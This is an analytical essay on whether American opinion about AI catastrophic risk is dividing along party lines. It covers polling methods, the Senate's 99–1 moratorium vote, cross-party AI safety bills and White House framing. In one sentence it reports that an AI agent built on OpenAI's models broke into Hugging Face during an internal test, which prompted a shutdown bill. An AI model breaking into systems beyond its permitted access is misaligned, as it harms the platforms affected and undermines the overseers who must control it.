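# Party politics and tribal loyalty in the debate over AI risk: is the issue polarising, and would that bias forecasts?

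## What is in dispute, and how polarisation is measured

Some people who build artificial intelligence, and some who study it, think it could one day cause a catastrophe. Others think the danger is remote or imaginary. For years the debate was mostly among researchers and had little to do with party politics, but by the autumn of 2026 it had reached American election campaigns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and President Donald Trump was resisting one, arguing that China would gain from it. This matters for estimating the danger because, if opinion about AI comes to follow party loyalty, the probabilities people give may reflect which side they are on more than what they know.

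On climate change and Covid-19, party membership came to predict what Americans believed about matters of fact. On its face, it should not predict people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because that chance depends on how AI systems behave, what people do with them and how well the safeguards work, and a voter's party changes none of these. How much risk a country should accept for economic growth, however, is a question of values, on which parties can differ without either being mistaken.

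A gap between the parties does not prove bias. Democrats and Republicans follow different news and trust different experts, so they start from different evidence. A forecast about AI also depends partly on who will govern. A Democrat who expects a Republican administration to leave AI companies alone has a reason to give a higher probability of harm. It is hard to distinguish that kind of reasoning from party loyalty, and impossible to do so from a poll percentage alone.

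### The probability, and why nobody can soon check it

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People in the field often state a probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe, which they call p(doom). The number often comes without a date or an exact definition, so two people who give the same figure may be estimating different things. One person's 10% may refer to extinction before 2100, while another's covers any permanent loss of control, at any time.

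Keeping score is a remedy for bias in ordinary forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and over hundreds of forecasts, careless and partisan forecasters score worse than others.

A p(doom) forecast is hard to judge because it concerns a single event that may be decades away. Suppose Ann gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and Ben gives 40%. If 2100 arrives safely, Ann's squared error is 0.0025 and Ben's is 0.16, but this large gap is only weak evidence that Ann was the better forecaster. She gave the safe outcome a 95% chance and he gave it 60%, so the outcome favours her by only about 1.6 to 1. An observer who had thought the two equally credible beforehand should now favour Ann with about 61% confidence. That result would come about 75 years after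 the forecasts would have been useful, and if the catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to score them.

Forecasters can still score one another on nearer-term questions, such as how fast AI systems will improve. But a good record on those questions is some, but only indirect, evidence that a forecaster's p(doom) is accurate. Someone whose p(doom) is based more on loyalty than on evidence can therefore go uncorrected for decades.

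### Sorting, polarisation and dislike

In everyday use, "polarisation" covers several different things. The *Political polarization* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as increasing "ideological and emotional division" between political groups. This definition combines what people think with how they feel about one another, and it leaves out another distinction that is important for AI.

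Party sorting occurs when opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership. Polarisation, in the strict sense, occurs when opinions move apart towards opposed extremes. The two often occur together, but neither requires the other. A hypothetical survey that asks 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can illustrate the difference. Their answers might change in two ways.

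| | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Very likely | Likely or very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: Democrats | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| At the start: Republicans | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| After sorting: Democrats | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 70% |
| After sorting: Republicans | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30% |
| After polarisation: Democrats | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| After polarisation: Republicans | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% |

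Sorting leaves the national totals unchanged, with 40 people still answering "very unlikely", 60 "unlikely", 60 "likely" and 40 "very likely". A report of only these totals would miss the change in the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer to the same question, which rises from 0 to 40. Polarisation leaves the gap at 0 but doubles the number of people at the two ends, from 80 to 160. If the answers are scored from 1 to 4, their standard deviation (a measure of spread) rises from 1.02 to 1.36 under polarisation and stays at 1.02 under sorting. Researchers therefore use the gap to detect sorting and the spread to detect polarisation, but most published polls on AI give only the gap.

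Even the gap can mislead if one looks only at its size. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely moved overall between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while the parties changed places: Democrats went from 11 points above Republicans to 12 points below. Someone who tracked only the width of the gap would have missed the whole thing. (The survey used an online sample not drawn at random, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

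Dislike of the other side, which political scientists call affective polarisation, is another separate quantity, because two groups can loathe each other while giving the same probability of catastrophe. Researchers usually ask people how warmly they feel towards their own group and towards the opposing one, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and subtract the second answer from the first. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an average difference of about 47 points among 1,800 Americans. The groups in that study were people for and against a position on an issue, and the question did not mention party, so strong dislike can arise between issue camps as well as between parties.

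Pollsters also define the two sides differently. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* divides people by ideology, comparing liberals with conservatives. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey for Politico in which the London firm Public First grouped people by how they had voted for president in 2024. These groupings overlap but are not the same, so a gap on one is not directly comparable with a gap on another.

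Sampling error is also larger for the gap between two parties than for the sample as a whole. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for its June survey of 3,488 adults. If each party made up half of that sample, the margin on the difference between them would be about 3.6 points, so a gap of two or three points may be due to sampling error alone.

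### Four opinions that polls run together

"Worried about AI" can mean at least four different opinions: general unease, belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, support for regulation, and trust in a party to handle AI. Headlines tend not to distinguish between them.

Pew's long-running question measures unease about AI. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, without mentioning catastrophe. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque quoted in the Los Angeles Times, fears that AI will cost people personal connections and make them lazy, but says the speed of its development does not bother her. She could truthfully report concern to Pew and still think there is no chance of an AI catastrophe.

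Surveys need a separate question to measure belief in catastrophe, and the wording of such questions varies a lot. In 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This comes much closer to measuring that belief, but it doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since a person may reasonably be very concerned about a 2% chance. The Public First survey offered grades of risk, from moderate to almost certain, which are closer to a forecast. People who think catastrophe is likely also don't necessarily treat AI as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, while 6% named AI among their top two issues.

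Support for regulation depends on people's views of government as well as their views of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Respondents' answers depend partly on what they think the government has already done and what it does well. Someone who fears extinction might still say "too much" because they think regulators are incompetent, and someone who dismisses that risk might say "too little" because they worry about fake videos or lost jobs.

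Trust in a party is likely to follow party lines more closely than other opinions do, since the question names the parties, but the results also depend on which answers are offered. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 84% of Republicans picked their own. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, respondents could say neither, and only about half of Republicans chose their own party. Different samples and dates may explain some of the gap, but a forced choice between two parties will make the public look more partisan than it is.

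Any of the four can divide along party lines without the others doing so. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that in June 2025 almost identical shares of the two parties were more concerned than excited about AI, but that the parties differed widely in their trust in the United States to regulate it. In the Public First survey, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but the two sides were 14 points apart on whether to pause its development.

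Academic scales can also obscure what people disagree about. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* averages responses to four statements, about job losses, losing control over our lives, military escalation and existential threats to humanity, into one score for perceived AI risk. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, which is the usual reason for averaging them. But the average cannot show whether the parties differ over jobs, extinction or both, and only extinction and a lasting loss of control bear directly on p(doom).

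### Tribes that are not parties

People debating AI risk online often say "tribes" where a political scientist would say "parties". This usage comes in large part from two bloggers whose readers included many of the people who later worked on AI safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* in 2007. He argued that people stop weighing evidence in the ordinary way when they argue about politics. He wrote that "arguments are soldiers", meaning that once people know their side, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point looks like treachery. He said that scientists who are level-headed at work stop being so when an issue acquires a "Blue or Green position". He took the colours from the chariot-racing factions of Byzantium so that they would match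 no modern party.

One of Yudkowsky's examples came from AI. In a standard puzzle in nonmonotonic reasoning, the branch of logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The problem is to decide whether Nixon was a pacifist. Yudkowsky objected that the example distracted every reader with political feelings and made Republican students unwelcome, without helping to teach the logic. He advised keeping current politics out of discussions that do not need it. He offered no data, only a brief evolutionary account in which losing an argument could get our ancestors killed. His essay is better read as a hypothesis, which experiments on party loyalty can test.

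Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, gave the word "tribe" its present sense in a 2014 essay, *I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup*. He described a red tribe and a blue tribe in American life, which lean Republican and Democratic but differ just as much in religion, music, food and sport. He added a smaller grey tribe, which has no party of its own and consists of libertarian-minded, irreligious people who read blogs and like technology.

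A tribe also doesn't need an ideology. In *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*, a later post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander drew on a 1950s experiment in which psychologists divided boys at a summer camp into two groups. The groups turned hostile almost as soon as each learned of the other. They named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, burned a flag and raided a cabin. The boys had no doctrine to quarrel over, so the experiment shows that rivalry can come before any disagreement. But it was one experiment on a small number of children, and we can learn little from it about how strong such feelings are among adults with careers and reputations.

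In the AI debate the nearest equivalent is a camp, a group held together by shared beliefs, institutions and friendships. The camps include safety advocates, scholars of AI ethics, and accelerationists, who want the technology to advance as fast as possible. A safety researcher who cuts her p(doom) from 50% to 5% may lose standing with her colleagues, and perhaps her funding, whichever party she votes for. A poll that divides people into Democrats and Republicans would not detect this pressure.

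### The American setting, and three views

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where two parties, the Democrats and the Republicans, hold nearly every elected office. Midterm elections, held halfway through a president's four-year term, fill the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterms of 3 November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The new Congress sits from January, but President Trump, a Republican, can still veto its bills, so almost any new law will need his support. AI was an issue in the campaign, but NPR reports that the main ones were the cost of living and perceived corruption. The fifty states also make their own laws, and part of the fight over AI is about preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state law.

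Observers of this debate hold roughly three views. Some think that Democrats and Republicans who disagree on most things share a worry about AI danger. Others think that the parties are already taking sides and that voters are beginning to follow. A third group thinks that estimates of catastrophe are distorted mainly by loyalty to camps within the AI field, rather than by loyalty to a party.

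## The case that worry about AI danger crosses party lines

Pollsters, legislators and campaigners all say that worry about AI crosses party lines, but they mean different things by it. Pollsters mean that voters in both parties give similar answers. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in April 2025 believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Legislators mean that they can work on the problem together. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was expressing a hope as well as an observation when he said in November 2026 that AI "should not be a partisan issue". Campaigners mean that they can recruit on the left and the right, and some have done so deliberately.

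The pollsters slightly overstate how much the parties agree. They describe the parties as "of one mind" on strict regulation, which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported. They add that party made no significant difference once they had adjusted for ideology, education, age and other traits. But liberals are mostly Democrats and conservatives are mostly Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties.

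### Different reasons for the same demand

The argument begins with what a loss of human control would do. Most political disputes are over who gets what, or whose way of life the law favours, so each party has something to defend. If people permanently lost control of AI, Democrats and Republicans would lose it together, and neither party's values give it a reason to welcome that. (The remedies are another matter, since audits and pauses cost some people much more than others.)

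Both parties are divided over the technology industry. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has tried to stop states from regulating AI, while Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee are prominent critics of the big technology companies. Among Democrats, Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, is quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) as saying that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, is much less conciliatory. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes him calling on the new majority to stop "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs".

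People can also reach similar demands for different reasons. Pope Leo XIV asks those who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Hawley, a populist, says that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Trade unions have jobs to protect. When Cruz's plan to stop states from regulating AI failed, he named a teachers' union leader among its enemies, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Sanders attacks the companies' owners and also cites scientists who fear extinction.

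A coalition like this is fairly easy to form because its members don't have to resolve their other disagreements. It is weak evidence of how likely any member thinks an AI catastrophe is, since people can want regulation without expecting a catastrophe.

### The 99–1 vote

The most cited evidence for this view is the Senate's 99–1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans had put the ten-year moratorium into the bill. The Senate's version of 5 June tied it to $500 million of new money for broadband, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that later wording put the broadband programme's whole $42 billion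 at stake.

Opposition to the clause came from both left and right. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell listed 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among its opponents. She wanted to save state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Blackburn said the clause could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Both senators wanted the clause removed, though a Democrat would be unlikely to give protecting conservatives as a reason.

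Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Cantwell rejected this version as well, calling it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The deal collapsed on the Monday. Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey (a Democrat) and Susan Collins (a Republican) in an amendment to strike the whole clause. The Senate passed the amendment shortly after four the next morning, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

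The governors and attorneys general are good evidence that many Republicans disliked the moratorium, although as state officials they also had their own powers to protect. The 99 Senate votes to strike it are much weaker evidence. Cruz voted to strike the clause after conceding that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the clause had been a sticking point for some conservatives who were being asked to pass the president's most important bill, so even a senator who liked the moratorium had a good reason to vote against it that night. A vote on the five-year compromise, which Cruz said Trump supported, would have been better evidence of how many Republicans wanted to restrain the states, but Cruz withdrew the compromise. Republican leaders soon tried again to override state AI laws.

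Cantwell and Blackburn also gave reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. They talked about children, consumers, artists and the rights of states, although the moratorium would have covered state laws on catastrophic risk too. The vote shows that distrust of technology companies crosses party lines, but it provides very little evidence about how likely senators thought a disaster was.

### Signatures and bills

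On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, released a public appeal that was more directly about catastrophe, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed.

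Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists some of the better-known signatories. Conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Evangelical leaders signed too, as O'Brien (2025) noted in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*.

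According to CBS News, the organisers included Bannon and Beck to try to appeal to Trump's movement, at a time when his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. So the list shows that some prominent people on the right would sign a call for a ban, but not how common that opinion is among Republicans. The signatories may also have had different fears, since the statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction.

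In Congress, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a month earlier. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme, which would assess, among other things, the risk of losing control of them. In October the two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar children from using AI companions.

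More bills followed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, on 23 July, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the act would require companies to remain able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

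The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, has attracted more attention. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and its five original cosponsors include the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require developers of the largest models to disclose information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent audits. In exchange, the bill as introduced would bar states from adding their own requirements in those areas.

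Obernolte is a useful example for this view because he is not a moderate by the usual tests. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that he voted against certifying the 2020 election and that Trump has endorsed him several times. But he has a master's degree in AI and calls it his "first calling", so he may be a poor guide to what other Republicans will do.

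In November 2026, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill requiring the National Security Agency to review powerful AI models before release. The bill would go further than Trump's June executive order, which left such reviews voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Cooperation across party lines declines as the measures get stronger. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place, and would outlaw superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* names three sponsors, Sanders and the House Democrats Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari. Bannon and Beck, who do not have to run for office, signed a call for much the same prohibition.

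### Taking the names off

The bills and signatures come from elites, but Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, tested which arguments appeal to voters. They wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that had already campaigned against preemption. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger local samples in Michigan and five Republican states. They showed people statements by five public figures in random order, without saying who had made them.

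| Who made the statement | The gist | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Those who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
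| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The ranking partly reflects how the statements are worded. Few people object to moral discernment, but agreeing with Andreessen's statement means accepting that AI may be the best thing civilisation has made. None of the five statements mentions extinction. Views on liability are a better clue to how people see loss of control. If a company's AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% would hold the company liable, about the same share as if its chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide.

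Leaving out the names made sense for measuring reactions to the arguments, but it also removed any party cue, a signal from a party's leaders about which position is their side's. A Democrat who agrees with an anonymous attack on rich elites might reconsider on learning that Hawley wrote it. Many respondents had no firm view. On Altman's statement, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed, and a cue might still move the 44% who did neither.

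Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that included candidates' parties. They showed each respondent one hypothetical Democrat or Republican with one position on AI, and asked whether that position made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump and Harris voters alike rewarded candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. They differed more over faster permits for the power plants that data centres need, which Democrats strongly opposed and Republicans had mixed views on. Republican-leaning voters in the most Republican states punished Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in Democratic states favoured them. Toscano and Stone advise some scepticism about people's reports of how they would change their votes.

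### Whether agreement survives attention

Parties can cooperate easily on an obscure issue, because few voters ask where their representative stands and party leaders have little reason to demand loyalty. Sceptics therefore suspect that the cross-party bills came about because AI mattered little politically, and that the agreement will break down once the issue matters more or requires the parties to give something up.

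Those who hold the cross-party view answer that AI has already become important to voters and the agreement has held. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an exit poll at that month's midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Sixteen days after the election, Moran and two Democrats launched a House caucus on AI safety. Smalley (2026) thought it notable that seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

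Counting the three co-chairs, eight of the 29 caucus members are Republicans. Three of the eight represent Utah, according to the list in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). The caucus includes Obernolte as well as Casar and Ansari, who want a ban, so joining does not commit a member to much.

Utah also has the best example of a Republican meeting resistance from his own party over AI. Doug Fiefia, a state representative, wrote a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still beat a sitting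 Republican senator in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. There is no evidence that AI decided the race, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not end his political career. He told an audience in December that he would bring the bill back, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Members of Congress have faced no comparable test. Liccardo said in September, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet." Few Republicans have therefore had to choose in a recorded vote between an AI safety law and their president. The FRONTIER Act was already under strain by 1 December because Trahan had drafted changes that Obernolte had not accepted. The changes would let stricter state laws stand and add audits for AI systems that help to build new ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go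 ahead without him.

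## The case that the parties are taking sides

The strain between Obernolte and Trahan resembles what *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes in state legislatures several years earlier. According to the paper, Democrats and Republicans could cooperate on AI at first because neither party had a position on it. A legislator in 2019 knew where her party stood on guns, but her party had no position on software that scores job interviews.

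### What sets off party loyalty

Jacobson and colleagues list four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party matter: how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue falls under. They illustrate these mainly with four state laws.

In 2019, Idaho legislators disagreed about how to define the problem with software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters of a bill to regulate the software first argued that it could be racially biased, and opponents called that worry theoretical. The Republican sponsor then argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software reaches its scores. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and both Republican-dominated chambers passed the bill unanimously.

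In Illinois, the choice of policy tool mattered more. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required companies to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

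Who testified seems to have made a difference in Colorado. When legislators debated insurers' use of AI in 2021, insurance and business groups opposed civil rights and consumer groups, and no academic testified. The vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed them, and some Republicans voted in favour. Businesses don't always oppose regulation. A trade association of bail insurers helped to draft the Idaho bill because the software threatened its members' trade.

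Jacobson and colleagues think it also helped that the facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police. The parties have long disagreed about policing, and adding schools moved the debate partly away from that dispute. The researchers call this tactic "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is an established field, such as criminal justice or education, with its own regular participants and party positions. AI affects so many of these fields that a bill's sponsors can often choose the one where the bill will face the least opposition.

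Jacobson and colleagues think such opportunities have become rarer. AI has become linked to subjects on which the parties already have fixed positions. Developers now coordinate their lobbying, which was scattered at first, and legislators have moved from notices and consent forms to rules that cost companies more. The researchers also suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted light rules to prevent heavier ones and Democrats accepted the same rules as a first step.

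Part of this argument rests on a thin survey of state legislators. The survey was emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans responded, none of them from California or Texas. Even if they were a random sample, a gap between the parties of less than about 18 points could be due to chance. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the parties. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

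The survey and the state laws also date from 2022 or earlier, before the release of ChatGPT, so the claim that cooperation has since become harder rests mostly on later events that Jacobson and colleagues cite. In their own data, party conflict grew in Illinois but eased in Colorado. I expect the triggers to be more useful for explaining what divides legislators than for predicting that the division will grow.

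Among local officials, however, the party gap over AI regulation narrowed between 2022 and 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. Greater attention to AI does not seem to have divided these officials further along party lines. But both surveys came before President Biden's main order on AI and well before Trump's return to office, so few of the officials would have felt pressure from their own party.

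Hatz and colleagues also found that officials' party predicted the policies they wanted better than the effects they expected from AI. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits. A p(doom) is an expectation about effects, so a party split over regulation need not extend to p(doom).

### The White House's reasons

The Trump administration has defined the problem as keeping America's lead. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In January that year Trump had ordered a new AI policy to strengthen America's "dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) says AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and in July Trump barred federal agencies from using models with such biases.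 He accused the Biden administration of wanting to regulate AI to "centralize it, censor it, control it, weaponize it", according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*.

Something similar happened in Colorado's insurance debate. A rule about testing models for dangerous behaviour has no obvious connection with censorship, but a Republican who hears the two mentioned together may judge the rule by his existing views on censorship.

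Trump's other main reason is competition with China. He argues that onerous regulation would slow American companies and help the country's foreign enemies, as Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports. Someone who believes that China will build dangerous systems whatever America does may oppose regulation on the grounds that American restraint would remove little of the danger and give up the lead. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will also oppose it. An official's opposition to regulation is therefore weak evidence of his p(doom).

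The administration also wants one national rulebook in place of fifty, and it has tried to get there without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the steps:

- On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The same order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
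- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement arguing that federal regulation already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

The Justice Department also sued over Colorado's AI law. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that critics consider much weaker. So Democrats in office have not always defended strict state laws. The White House has not rejected every precaution either. Trump's June order on voluntary reviews still stands after the election, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). A voluntary scheme fits the preference for lighter oversight that Jacobson and colleagues found among Republican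 legislators.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the order, the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY!" (quoted in News' *Trump calls users of term artificial intelligence the enemy*, 2026). He named no consequences, and the order does not bind private companies, but Meta and Elon Musk have adopted the new name, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

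A name marks loyalty well because nobody can discuss the subject without using one. Safety advocates were already using "superintelligence" for the future machine that many of them wanted banned. An opinion article in Talking Points Memo argues that Trump has partly weakened their warning, because his order for now applies the term to technologies that federal law already calls AI. This also creates a problem for pollsters, because when they ask how dangerous superintelligence is, some people will now think of a hypothetical machine and others of the chatbot on their phone, or of Trump.

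There is little sign so far that Republicans in general treat the old name as disloyal. On 22 November the National Governors Association published principles on AI. Two of the four governors who lead its AI council, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, are Republicans. They warned that America "will not win the AI technological race" if the public lacks faith in its safety. Townhall, a conservative site, reported this without using Trump's term.

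### The Democrats' reasons

Democrats' demands run from more disclosure to an outright ban. The most drastic bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, punish illegal development about as severely as the law punishes building nuclear weapons. That penalty makes sense only to people who take the danger very seriously, but the bill has three sponsors and is far from being the party's position.

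Most leading Democrats talk more about the companies' owners. Casar says the new House majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own technology risks human extinction. HR NEWS reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that House progressives have introduced a resolution against any government bailout if the AI boom collapses.

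In that line, Ossoff warns of catastrophe and also attacks the rich. Democrats have long campaigned against concentrated wealth, so this is an effective way to interest their voters in extinction risk. The rest of the speech might put off a Republican who shares Ossoff's fear, just as the administration's talk of censorship might put off a Democrat who worries about China.

### Following the money

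Two groups of AI donors spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name) wants stricter oversight. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

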